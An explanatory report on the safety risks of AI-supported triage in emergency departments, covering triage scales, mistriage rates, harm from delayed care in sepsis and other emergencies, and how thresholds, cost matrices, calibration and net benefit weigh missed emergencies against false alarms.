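# Safety risks of AI-supported clinical decisions in emergency departments: undertreatment, overtreatment and misallocated resources

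## What does an emergency department decide, and where does AI come in?

An emergency department treats people who arrive at a hospital without an appointment, with anything from a sore throat to a cardiac arrest. The CDC's *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics*, a federal survey, reports about 155 million visits in the United States in 2022. Departments rarely have enough staff and beds to see everyone at once, so staff sort arriving patients by urgency, a step called triage, and the less urgent patients wait.

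Hospitals have begun using AI to advise on this sorting and on the decisions that follow it. If the advice understates the danger, a sick patient may wait too long or go home untreated. When it overstates the danger, a bed, a scan or an hour of a nurse's time goes to someone who could have done without it, while another patient in the waiting room may need it more. Harden reported in *AI in Emergency Medicine* in August 2026 that the tools in US departments so far mostly support clinicians rather than decide alone. Most of the harm therefore involves a human decision as well.

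### From the door to discharge or a ward

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) includes a teaching example of a 45-year-old whose left lower leg has been painful and swollen for two days, since a 12-hour car trip. The patient may have a blood clot in a deep vein, which can break loose and lodge in the lungs.

A triage nurse sees the patient first, asks about the complaint, checks pulse, breathing and oxygen, and assigns an urgency level. This level is a judgement of acuity, meaning how urgent and severe the condition is. The patient's place in the queue is a separate decision that also depends on who else is waiting and which beds are free. In practice, staff often treat the two as one decision. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to lower a patient's urgency level because the department is full, and calls this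 dangerous. An AI model trained on the levels nurses assigned in the past will reproduce any distortions that crowding caused.

A doctor then examines the patient and chooses tests, in this case probably blood work and an ultrasound of the leg veins. The results guide treatment, which would be a blood thinner for a clot or perhaps only advice for a strained muscle. The final decision, called the disposition, is whether to send the patient home, admit them to a ward or intensive care, or transfer them to another hospital.

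The median US emergency department visit lasted 162 minutes in the year to September 2025, according to federal data in Axios' *Americans spend more than 2.5 hours in the ER* (2026), and ranged from 110 minutes in North Dakota to 303 in Washington, D.C. About 2% of patients left before anyone saw them, and more than 20% waited longer than recommended for their triage level.

Patients may also have to wait for a bed after they are admitted, which hospitals call boarding. Axios cites a study in the medical journal JAMA in which nearly a quarter of patients who needed inpatient care waited at least four hours for a bed. Inpatient care can begin during this wait. The University of Michigan's *Waiting for a bed, but not for care* describes hospitals where inpatient teams take over patients who are still in the emergency department.

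### How the urgency level comes about

Most American nurses assign the level with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association, which now owns it, reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in order.

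- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? Someone who is unresponsive or not breathing gets level 1.
- Is this a high-risk situation? A patient who may soon deteriorate, is newly confused or is in severe pain or distress gets level 2.
- How many different resources will the patient probably need before a doctor can decide where they go next? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
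- Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider a level of 3, 4 or 5.

The nurse counts types of resource rather than individual tests, so a blood count and an electrolyte panel are one resource (laboratory work), while a blood count and a chest X-ray are two. Intravenous fluids count as a resource, but tablets, crutches and repeat prescriptions don't. A healthy three-year-old with earache needs only an examination and a prescription, and is assigned level 5. A 19-year-old with a sore throat also needs a throat culture and is assigned level 4, or level 5 if the local department doesn't routinely take cultures. The patient with the swollen leg needs laboratory work and a vascular study, and is assigned level 3.

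The lower half of the scale thus largely predicts how much work a patient will need. Nurses use it to sort patients they have already judged stable and to help send simple cases to a faster part of the department. It is a poor guide to the difference in danger between patients at level 3 and level 4.

The Manchester Triage System is common in Germany and much of Europe. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nurse picks one of 53 flow charts according to the complaint, such as "chest pain" or "limb problems", and works through its criteria to assign one of five colours, from red through orange, yellow and green to blue. Each colour carries a latest time by which a physician should see the patient. The ESI sets no such times. A tool that predicts ESI levels therefore can't simply be relabelled for a Manchester hospital,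 because level 3 is a prediction about the tests a patient will need, not a deadline like yellow.

### Four kinds of tool

Most of the tools in this report are clinical decision support software, which advises a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The tools differ in their inputs, their outputs and who acts on those outputs.

Risk scores are used mainly by triage nurses. They combine what the hospital knows at triage, which is the patient's age, vital signs, earlier visits and often the nurse's typed notes, to estimate, for instance, how likely the patient is to need intensive care or admission. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology, and much of their evidence on AI concerns such scores. Some models also use the data to suggest a triage level.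 In *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) plan a model of this kind for seven Swiss departments. It would predict both the triage level, from 1 to 5, and how likely mistriage is.

An alert monitors a patient for one condition. The usual example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software checks vital signs and laboratory results as they enter the record and warns the treating nurse or doctor when the predicted risk passes a decision threshold, the level above which the tool recommends action. Unlike a score computed once at triage, an alert can fire hours into the visit and more than once.

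Scan-prioritising software changes the order in which specialists look at medical images, such as CT scans of the head. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, created a device class for it in February 2018. FDA (2020) describes the software as helping to prioritise images and notifying a designated list of clinicians. When the software moves one scan up the reading queue, others move down.

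Large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots, take in text. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) typed a short description of each patient at a hospital in Riyadh into ChatGPT (age, sex, other illnesses, complaint, vital signs) and asked for a level on the Canadian triage scale. They used GPT-4, which has long been superseded, so the study is more useful as an example of the set-up than as evidence of what current models can do. Patients use other LLM tools directly, sometimes before leaving home, with no nurse in between.

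### What counts as an error

Undertriage means assigning a patient a less urgent triage level than their condition warrants, and overtriage means assigning a more urgent one. Both terms refer only to the triage level. Undertreatment means omitting or delaying a test, treatment or admission that the patient needed. Overtreatment means providing one whose expected harm exceeds its benefit to the patient.

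Undertriage and overtriage often don't coincide with undertreatment and overtreatment. If the nurse gives the swollen leg a 5 but the doctor still orders the ultrasound promptly, the patient was undertriaged but not undertreated. A normal ultrasound doesn't prove overtreatment either, because overtreatment depends on the harm and benefit one could expect before the test.

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it doesn't flag. Suppose a tool or a nurse sorts 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are truly urgent. These numbers are invented but not far from those in studies of the ESI.

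| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 80%, because 80 of the 100 urgent patients are flagged. Specificity is also 80%, because 720 of the 900 non-urgent patients are not flagged. The 20 urgent patients who are not flagged are undertriaged, and the 180 non-urgent patients who are flagged are overtriaged. Although the two rates are equal, false alarms outnumber missed emergencies nine to one because most patients are not urgent.

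Using the table requires knowing which patients were "truly urgent". Studies decide this with a reference standard, the answer against which they score the tool, but there is no agreed standard for triage. Many researchers use later outcomes such as death or admission to intensive care. Sibilio and colleagues object that this overlooks people who should not wait even though their lives are not at risk, such as a patient in agony from a kidney stone. Expert panels can take pain into account, but experts disagree, and they often judge from a record that includes findings the triage nurse never had.

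A third option is to score the tool against the clinician who did the triage, but this measures agreement, not accuracy. In the Riyadh study, ChatGPT and the emergency physicians agreed on about 86% of patients. A senior consultant reviewed only the cases where they differed, so the review would have missed any mistake they both made.

Even when the standard is agreed, the measured error rate can vary widely depending on how error is defined. An October 2026 review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The lowest rate may partly reflect a stricter definition that counted only undertriage involving harm.

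### How often nurses get the level wrong

AI advice is an alternative to human triage, which is far from perfect. The largest study of human triage accuracy, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covered 5.3 million adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California between 2016 and 2020.

Five million records were too many to review by hand, so the team wrote rules that a computer could apply. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked events in patients' care in four tiers. The top tier covered lifesaving measures taken within an hour of arrival, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. The second covered certain critical drugs and the same measures taken later in the visit. The rules then compared each patient's assigned level with the care that followed. A level 3 patient counted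 as undertriaged if any intervention from the top two tiers took place, and a level 5 patient if the department used any resource. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. Pairs of clinicians checked 200 records without knowing the computer's classification and agreed with it in 96% of them.

By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, rating 3.3% too low and 28.9% too high. The 3.3% is a poor guide to how often nurses missed critical illness, because it is a share of all visits and critical illness is rare. Among patients who later had an intervention from the top two tiers, nurses had given only 65.9% a level of 1 or 2 (the sensitivity), so about one critically ill patient in three started out in the middle or at the bottom of the scale. Some of these patients had strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs. Specificity was 83.4%.

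Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the undertriage and a quarter of the overtriage as "meaningful". The team's *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (2026) found only small average delays after mistriage. Much of the undertriage at level 3 involved patients who were given concentrated sugar solution, typically for low blood sugar.

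The overtriage figure is more questionable. Nurses using the ESI are supposed to assign level 2 based on risk alone, yet the rules classify level 2 patients as overtriaged if they then used few resources. A nurse who had good reason to suspect a stroke would be counted as wrong if the patient turned out to be well. Resource use can also depend on the triage level it is used to check, because a doctor may order more tests when the nurse has chosen a higher level. The data come from one health system using version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 replaced in 2023.

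Mistriage estimates vary widely in other studies. Sax and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 12% to 45% for the ESI, and Sibilio and colleagues give a range of 14.5% to 33% across triage systems. Some groups fare worse. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) reports that staff overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5% of about 75,000 behavioural health visits. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* (2026) reports that 34.4% of severely injured patients aged 65 and over in Kraków were undertriaged. Many of those with head injuries were fully conscious, which may have hidden how badly hurt they were. The two undertriage figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all visits and the second is a share of severely injured patients.

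*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with about 511,000 patients and found a higher sensitivity for the ESI than Kaiser's 66%. Sensitivity was roughly 82% for both early death and admission to intensive care, so nurses missed about one critically ill patient in five. Individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. Kaiser's figure is probably lower in part because Kaiser's rules count a patient who got sugar solution and went home as critically ill, while a standard of death or intensive care does not.

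A developer whose tool catches 80% of critically ill patients could therefore claim that it beats nurses or only matches them, depending on which of these studies the developer compares it with. Either claim means little unless the tool and the nurses triage the same patients and are scored by the same rule.

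## How does a wrong urgency level harm a patient?

A wrong urgency level harms a patient only by affecting the care that follows. A nurse, a doctor or a routine check can catch the mistake at several points before it causes an injury.

### When the level is too low

A hypothetical 74-year-old man feels weak and has stopped eating. He has an infection that will soon cause septic shock, in which blood pressure falls too low to supply the organs. His temperature is normal and his pulse is 96, just under the limit at which a nurse using the ESI should reconsider his urgency level.

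1. A risk score rates him as low-risk, because his age, vital signs and typed notes contain nothing alarming. A second set of vital signs, or a daughter who mentions that he was muddled at breakfast, could change the estimate.
2. The triage nurse accepts the score. She can override it if he looks worse than his numbers, though clinicians don't always do so.
3. She assigns level 3, although new confusion would have justified level 2. A senior nurse who looks through the waiting list may still raise it.
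4. He sits in the waiting room behind the level 2 patients, with no monitor attached. Staff can reduce the risk by repeating his vital signs on a schedule or by taking blood while he waits.
5. His blood pressure drops. If someone reassesses him now, he moves to the front of the queue, and the original error has cost him perhaps an hour.
6. If nobody does, his kidneys and other organs go short of blood, and the antibiotics arrive after damage they can't reverse.

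How much a wrong urgency level harms a patient depends heavily on reassessment in the waiting room, which is often weak. Nwadinigwe, Oduoye and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment*, reviewed triage in poorer countries and describe the level as a snapshot that staff seldom update. In some hospitals there, staff recorded vital signs for fewer than a quarter of children. They propose software that keeps recalculating each patient's risk. Such software could help the man in the example, but only if someone measures his blood pressure again. If it misjudged him on arrival because his record was missing information, it may misjudge him an hour later for the same reason.

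A blood test can also show that a patient's urgency level is wrong. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen. *ESI Stratified by Lactate* (Mansella, 2026) studied admitted patients whose doctors had chosen to measure lactate. Among those at level 3, 1.6% of the 1,254 with low lactate died in hospital, against 8 of the 53 (15.1%) with high lactate. Eight deaths are few, but the gap suggests that some very ill patients are given a middle urgency level and are recognised only after a test.

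### When the level is too high

Suppose the software flags a 30-year-old with flu and a fast pulse as having probable sepsis, and the nurse assigns level 2. Often the patient loses only time, because a doctor examines them, doubts the warning and sends them home. The doctor's examination is the main safeguard, but a high urgency level may itself prompt more tests, as Sax and colleagues suspected in 2023.

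If the doctor follows the warning, the treatment for sepsis can itself harm the patient. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the main international guideline, suggests at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram within three hours for septic shock. That is about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult, enough to cause trouble in someone with a weak heart. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and gut infections, and their overuse breeds resistant bacteria. According to Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, in *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (2017), earlier American efforts to mandate fast antibiotics for pneumonia, which did not involve AI, ended partly because doctors overused the drugs. For a patient who is not in shock and probably has no infection, the current sepsis guideline suggests deferring antibiotics and watching closely.

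### Five million visits and an average delay of eight minutes

The largest study of how much triage errors delay care in practice is by Sax and colleagues (2026), which again draws on 5.3 million adult visits to Kaiser's 21 departments. Nurses assigned the levels without AI advice, so the study informs only the link between a wrong level and its consequences.

After adjustment for differences between patients, high-acuity patients whom nurses had undertriaged waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged ones. Low-acuity patients whom nurses had overtriaged were delayed by 3 minutes and stayed 42 minutes longer than other low-acuity patients. For children, the extra stay was 36 minutes, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children*.

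An urgency level that is too high can delay care, probably because it keeps patients with simple problems out of the faster area meant for them. A patient with a sprained wrist would go to that area at level 4 but queue for the main department at level 3.

Kaiser Permanente reports that the adult study found no increased risk of death associated with undertriage or with the delay. Its summary gives no margin of error, so it is unclear how large an increase the study could have missed.

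These results suggest that not every triage error is dangerous. About a third of the high-acuity patients were first assigned too low an urgency level. If each of those errors had put the patient in serious danger, a study of five million visits should have shown longer delays and more deaths. Most of the errors evidently did not lead to harm, either because something later in the process prevented it or because a few minutes made no difference to the patient. Multiplying an AI tool's undertriage rate by the number of patients would therefore overestimate the number of injuries.

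However, the small averages don't show that undertriage is safe, because a few patients may still wait much longer. If 96 of 100 undertriaged patients lost no time and the other four waited 200 minutes longer, the average delay would be only 8 minutes. A safety assessment should focus on those four patients.

The team's definition of error can also miss harm. Because the rules base urgency on the care given, a level 3 patient with a missed heart attack who goes home and dies there counts as correctly triaged, or even as overtriaged if they had few tests. The same applies to a patient who is admitted to an ordinary ward and collapses the next day. The 2023 study also excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them, and the 2026 study covers almost exactly the same visits. The figures would therefore omit patients who gave up waiting because their level was too low.

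Equal death rates among undertriaged and correctly triaged critical patients could also hide some deaths caused by delay. Patients whom nurses correctly rate as critical tend to look critically ill, and many die despite prompt care. Undertriaged patients may have been in less danger to begin with, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for this.

*Right patient to the right place*, a study of how ambulance crews triaged people with major injuries, did find a difference in deaths. Among patients matched for severity and other characteristics, 20% of those undertriaged died in hospital, compared with 13% of those triaged correctly. But ambulance triage can affect which hospital a patient reaches, and going to the wrong hospital is harder to correct than being in the wrong place in a queue. The figures are therefore weak evidence about triage errors made in the emergency department itself.

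### How harm grows with delay in septic shock

An 8-minute delay is harmless for a patient with a sore throat but may matter a good deal in septic shock. Liu and colleagues studied 35,000 patients treated for sepsis in the same 21 Kaiser departments between 2010 and 2013, all of whom received antibiotics within six hours. Each additional hour before the first dose was associated with 9% higher odds of dying in hospital. Mortality rose by 0.3 percentage points per hour of delay in the mildest group and by 1.8 points in septic shock, where 26% of patients died. Triage nurses had placed only about 70% of the patients with septic shock in the two most urgent levels.

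A lower urgency level seems to delay antibiotics. HCPLive reported on a study of 937 patients with sepsis. Patients whom nurses rated "urgent" waited 30 minutes longer for antibiotics than those rated "emergent", the next level up. The patients rated "urgent" had more abnormal vital signs and test results.

Combining these findings gives a rough estimate of the extra deaths. If undertriage delays antibiotics by half an hour, and each hour of delay raises mortality in septic shock by 1.8 percentage points, undertriage would cause about one extra death per 110 such patients. In the mildest group, it would cause roughly one per 670. These figures assume that the delay is the same in both groups. They also assume that delay itself raises the risk of death, which researchers dispute.

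No randomised trial has settled whether earlier antibiotics reduce deaths from sepsis, and the observational studies disagree. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, a Korean study of 3,035 patients, found about a third lower odds of death in septic shock when patients received antibiotics within an hour, but no clear benefit in sepsis without shock. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, a study of 2,215 patients, found no increase in deaths with each hour of delay, even among patients in shock.

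One reason for the disagreement is that doctors treat the sickest patients first. In the raw Kaiser data, 11.4% of patients who got antibiotics within the first hour died, compared with 9.5% of those who got them in the second hour. The harm from delay appeared only after Liu and colleagues adjusted for how ill each patient was. If they didn't adjust enough, the true harm is larger than their estimate.

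Vague symptoms may bias the estimate in the other direction. *Presenting Symptoms Independently Predict Mortality in Septic Shock* (2018) covered patients at a large American hospital. Those with vague complaints, like the man in the example, waited a median of 1.6 hours for antibiotics, compared with 0.8 hours for the others, and 34% of them died, compared with 16%. They were also sicker, so a study that ignores symptoms can count deaths that had other causes as deaths from delay.

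Delaying antibiotics may also make an infection more likely to progress to septic shock. Relias Media's *Delaying Antibiotics in Patients with Suspected Infection Increases Risk of Septic Shock* describes a study in which each hour before antibiotics raised this risk by about 4%. That is a relative increase, so a 10% risk would become 10.4%.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends antibiotics within an hour of recognising possible septic shock, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. This seems sensible, since waiting is considered unwise but the exact harm from an hour's delay is uncertain. For possible sepsis without shock, the guideline allows up to three hours for investigation, so a moderate triage delay is less likely to harm these patients.

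### Why the level matters less in a heart attack

A heart attack is at least as urgent, but the triage level may have little effect on how soon staff detect it. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied three emergencies in the Kaiser departments. The largest group, 4,534 patients, had the type of heart attack that usually involves a blocked coronary artery and shows on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In earlier studies, patients who waited longer for doctors to reopen the artery were more likely to die or have another heart attack.

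Nurses gave 16.1% of these heart attack patients only a mid-range urgency level. Even so, undertriaged and correctly triaged patients both typically had an ECG ordered less than five minutes after arrival, and the typical times for the two groups were within a minute of each other. All 21 departments let triage nurses start a rapid ECG under a standing protocol, without waiting for a doctor. Staff can therefore detect the heart attack whatever level the patient has, so a wrong level from an AI tool would probably do little damage at this stage. The protocol protects patients less if their first ECG looks normal.

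The other two conditions, aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), have no such quick test for everyone. Both are easy to miss at triage. Fewer than half of the patients with aortic dissection complained of chest pain when they came in, and fewer than half of those with subarachnoid haemorrhage complained of headache.

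| | Undertriaged | Correctly triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Torn aorta: chest scan ordered | 46 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Torn aorta: drug to slow the heart ordered | 48 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Torn aorta: total time in department | 359 minutes | 295 minutes |
| Brain bleed: head scan ordered | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Brain bleed: blood pressure drug ordered | 118 minutes | 85 minutes |

The delay before a head scan is too short to matter much, and doctors disagree about how much lowering blood pressure helps after a brain bleed. The extra 64 minutes for patients with a torn aorta is more worrying because it delays the move to surgery or specialist care. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients with a tear close to the heart die in each hour after symptoms begin. At that rate, an extra hour's delay would kill between one in 200 and one in 50 of these patients. However,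 some of the data behind those estimates date from 1958, and their study didn't measure deaths.

It probably also understates the delays. The times are geometric means, which give little weight to the longest waits. For waits of 10, 10, 10 and 640 minutes, the ordinary mean is about 168 minutes and the geometric mean only 28. Patients who died before diagnosis are missing. Under the rules, a level 2 patient also counts as undertriaged if lifesaving treatment began within an hour, because that treatment is taken as a sign that the patient should have had level 1. Some patients were therefore counted as undertriaged because staff treated them fast.

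Hospitals could avoid many of these delays by giving a high urgency level to everyone who might have a torn aorta or a brain bleed. Sax and colleagues reject this approach because so many people come in with similar symptoms that prioritizing them all would overwhelm the department.

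## How should a missed emergency be weighed against a false alarm?

A tool that flags more patients will miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms. The best threshold for flagging a patient can be calculated from how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### From two costs to one threshold

Suppose a tool estimates a probability p that a patient is an emergency. Let C_over be the harm of a false alarm, where a non-urgent patient is flagged, compared with leaving that patient in the queue. Let C_under be the harm of a miss, where an emergency is not flagged, compared with flagging it. C_under excludes harm that no flag could have prevented.

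- Flagging the patient costs (1 − p) × C_over on average.
- Not flagging the patient costs p × C_under on average.

The tool should flag the patient when not flagging would cost more, which is when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

The risk threshold for flagging a patient depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The tool should then flag a patient with a 5% risk, even though 19 out of 20 such patients will not have an emergency.

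The rule also works in reverse, so every threshold implies how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a hospital that sets its sepsis alert at 30% is treating a missed case as only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

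### A department with 10,000 visits

Suppose 300 of 10,000 visits are emergencies, and the hospital can run its tool at either of two thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| Emergencies flagged | 240 | 270 |
| Emergencies missed | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms | 970 | 2,425 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses from 60 to 30 but adds 1,455 false alarms, or 48.5 for each miss avoided. The change reduces total harm only if a miss is more than 48.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is only 20 times as harmful, the extra false alarms do as much harm as about 73 misses, more than the 30 avoided.

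The hospital should judge the change by the 1,485 patients whom the tool flags only at the low threshold. Of these, 30 are emergencies, or 2%, which is below 4.8%. This is easy to miss in the totals, because 10% of all patients flagged at the low threshold are emergencies.

A better tool can avoid each missed emergency with fewer additional false alarms. Ashour and colleagues projected that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses than conventional triage but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even the least favourable combination of those figures is ten additional false alarms per miss avoided. The projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is, and nobody has observed these results in a hospital.

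### When the error is two levels or more

Triage scales have five levels, so classing patients only as "flagged" or "missed" is a simplification. A level 1 patient assigned level 2 will still be seen quickly, while one assigned level 4 may sit in the waiting room for hours. A cost matrix therefore gives each combination of warranted and assigned level its own harm value. The values below are invented, and a value of 1 is the harm of assigning level 3 to a level 4 patient.

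| Warranted level | Given 1 | Given 2 | Given 3 | Given 4 | Given 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The tool should choose the level with the lowest expected harm, even if another level is more likely to be correct. For example, a patient might have a 12% chance of warranting level 2, a 58% chance of level 3 and a 30% chance of level 4. Assigning level 3 has an expected harm of 0.12 × 20 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.7. Assigning level 2 has an expected harm of 0.58 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 = 2.36, so level 2 is the better choice, even though it is probably not the correct level.

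Tools can also differ greatly in how far off their errors are. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two versions of a patient-facing tool on 10,030 cases. When one version undertriaged level 1 patients, it almost always assigned them level 2. The other assigned 45.1% of level 1 patients to level 3 or a less urgent level. By the weights in the table, each of those errors is at least six times as bad as assigning level 2.

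Some researchers count the worst errors separately instead of assigning a weight to every error. *ELICITED* (2026) defines "catastrophic" undertriage as giving level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. This is simple and avoids arguments about exact weights, but it leaves out level 2 patients who are given level 3, which is a more common way for emergency patients to end up in the waiting room.

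A scoring rule can also hide a serious error by not penalising it. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three LLMs on invented patients based on records from Nigerian primary care. The models could treat the patient on the spot, refer them within the day or refer them immediately. An earlier safety score accepted either kind of referral for an emergency, and all three models scored 100% on it. But the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, had referred only 23 of the 100 emergencies immediately and the other 77 within the day. The paper's new cost matrix gives each of those 77 errors a penalty of 8, compared with 20 for treating an emergency on the spot.

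Overtriage can also be scored leniently. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM repeatedly rewrite triage programs and kept those that scored best. Part of the score for ESI levels counted overtriage by one level as correct. That may be reasonable on a quiet night, but selecting programs this way does little to prevent such errors on a busy one. Another of their programs, selected partly for catching emergencies, caught every emergency in a new set of cases but overtriaged many of the other patients.

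### Why accuracy and the area under the curve don't settle it

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a tool classifies correctly. In the example of 10,000 visits, it is about 90% at the high threshold and 75% at the low one, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which corresponds to flagging patients only when their risk of an emergency is at least 50%. Few people would want a nurse to wait for a risk that high before acting.

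Models with similar totals can also err in opposite directions. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of LLMs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest undertriage rate but fairly high overtriage, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest overtriage rate but missed more of the urgent cases. Both models are now out of date.

Developers sometimes choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the Youden index). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject this method because it implicitly sets the threshold at the share of patients who have the condition. In the example that share is 3%, so the developer would treat a miss as 32 times as bad as a false alarm. In a hospital where 10% of patients are emergencies, the same method would treat a miss as only nine times as bad, even though the harm to a missed patient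 is the same.

The most commonly reported score for risk models is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with an emergency a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is the same whether the hospital runs the tool at the high or the low setting.

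A score with a perfect AUC can still miss patients if its alarm threshold is too high. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* reports two scores for heart attacks and related conditions that ranked every affected patient above every unaffected one. At the thresholds in use, one missed 1 of 11 affected patients and the other missed 2 of 26. For each score, some lower threshold would have caught all of them with no false alarms.

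Ashour and colleagues pooled AUCs in their review because most of the studies didn't report sensitivity and specificity at comparable thresholds. Their pooled result therefore can't show whether the tools beat ordinary triage at a threshold a hospital would use.

The threshold rule also requires the tool to be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the patients it gives a 5% risk really have an emergency. If a tool reports half the true risk, a hospital that sets the threshold at 4.8% will flag only patients whose true risk is above 9.5%, as if a miss were 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times. The AUC doesn't measure this error. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, although the tool would then flag almost no one.

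Hospitals often have to recheck a model's calibration locally. Van Calster and colleagues tested, on new patients, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It distinguished malignant from benign tumours well (AUC 0.91), but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. If a tool outputs only a triage level, the hospital can't check the underlying risk estimates or adjust the threshold.

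### Comparing thresholds by net benefit

Net benefit combines hits and false alarms into one number, using the cost ratio that the threshold implies. For n patients and a threshold probability t, the formula is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a ratio of 20, t / (1 − t) is 1/20, so 20 false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching one emergency. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. The table shows the formula's results per 10,000 visits for the two settings in the example and for a policy of flagging everyone.

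| A miss is worse by a factor of | Implied threshold | High threshold | Low threshold | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 143 | 28 | −670 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 192 | 149 | −185 |
| 48.5 | 2.0% | 220 | 220 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 230 | 246 | 203 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 237 | 262 | 268 |

The high setting is best if a missed emergency is considered 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the low setting is best if it is considered 100 times as bad. Above about 240 times, the hospital would do better to switch the tool off and treat every patient as an emergency, at least if each false alarm remained as bad as before.

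Decision curve analysis plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. The table holds the two settings fixed, whereas this method recalculates which patients the tool would flag at each threshold. *Prehospital Large-Vessel Occlusion Stroke Detection Scales* applies it to checklists that ambulance crews use to spot strokes caused by a blocked large artery. Only some hospitals can remove such a clot mechanically, so the crew must decide where to go. Up to a threshold of 3%, taking every patient to a hospital that can remove clots had the highest net benefit. Beyond that, the best option was a checklist called EMSA up to 7%, one called RACE from 8% to 27%, and a third up to 40%. Above 40%, going to the nearest stroke centre was best. The best checklist therefore depends on how heavily a missed stroke is weighed against a false alarm.

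### What trauma care tolerates

Trauma care has published limits for both kinds of error. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* notes that there is no standard acceptable error rate for emergency patients in general, but that the American College of Surgeons suggests 5% undertriage and 25% to 35% overtriage for trauma patients. Iowa's health department (Iowa HHS) uses a checklist for trauma centres that lists undertriage below 5% as an "optimal goal".

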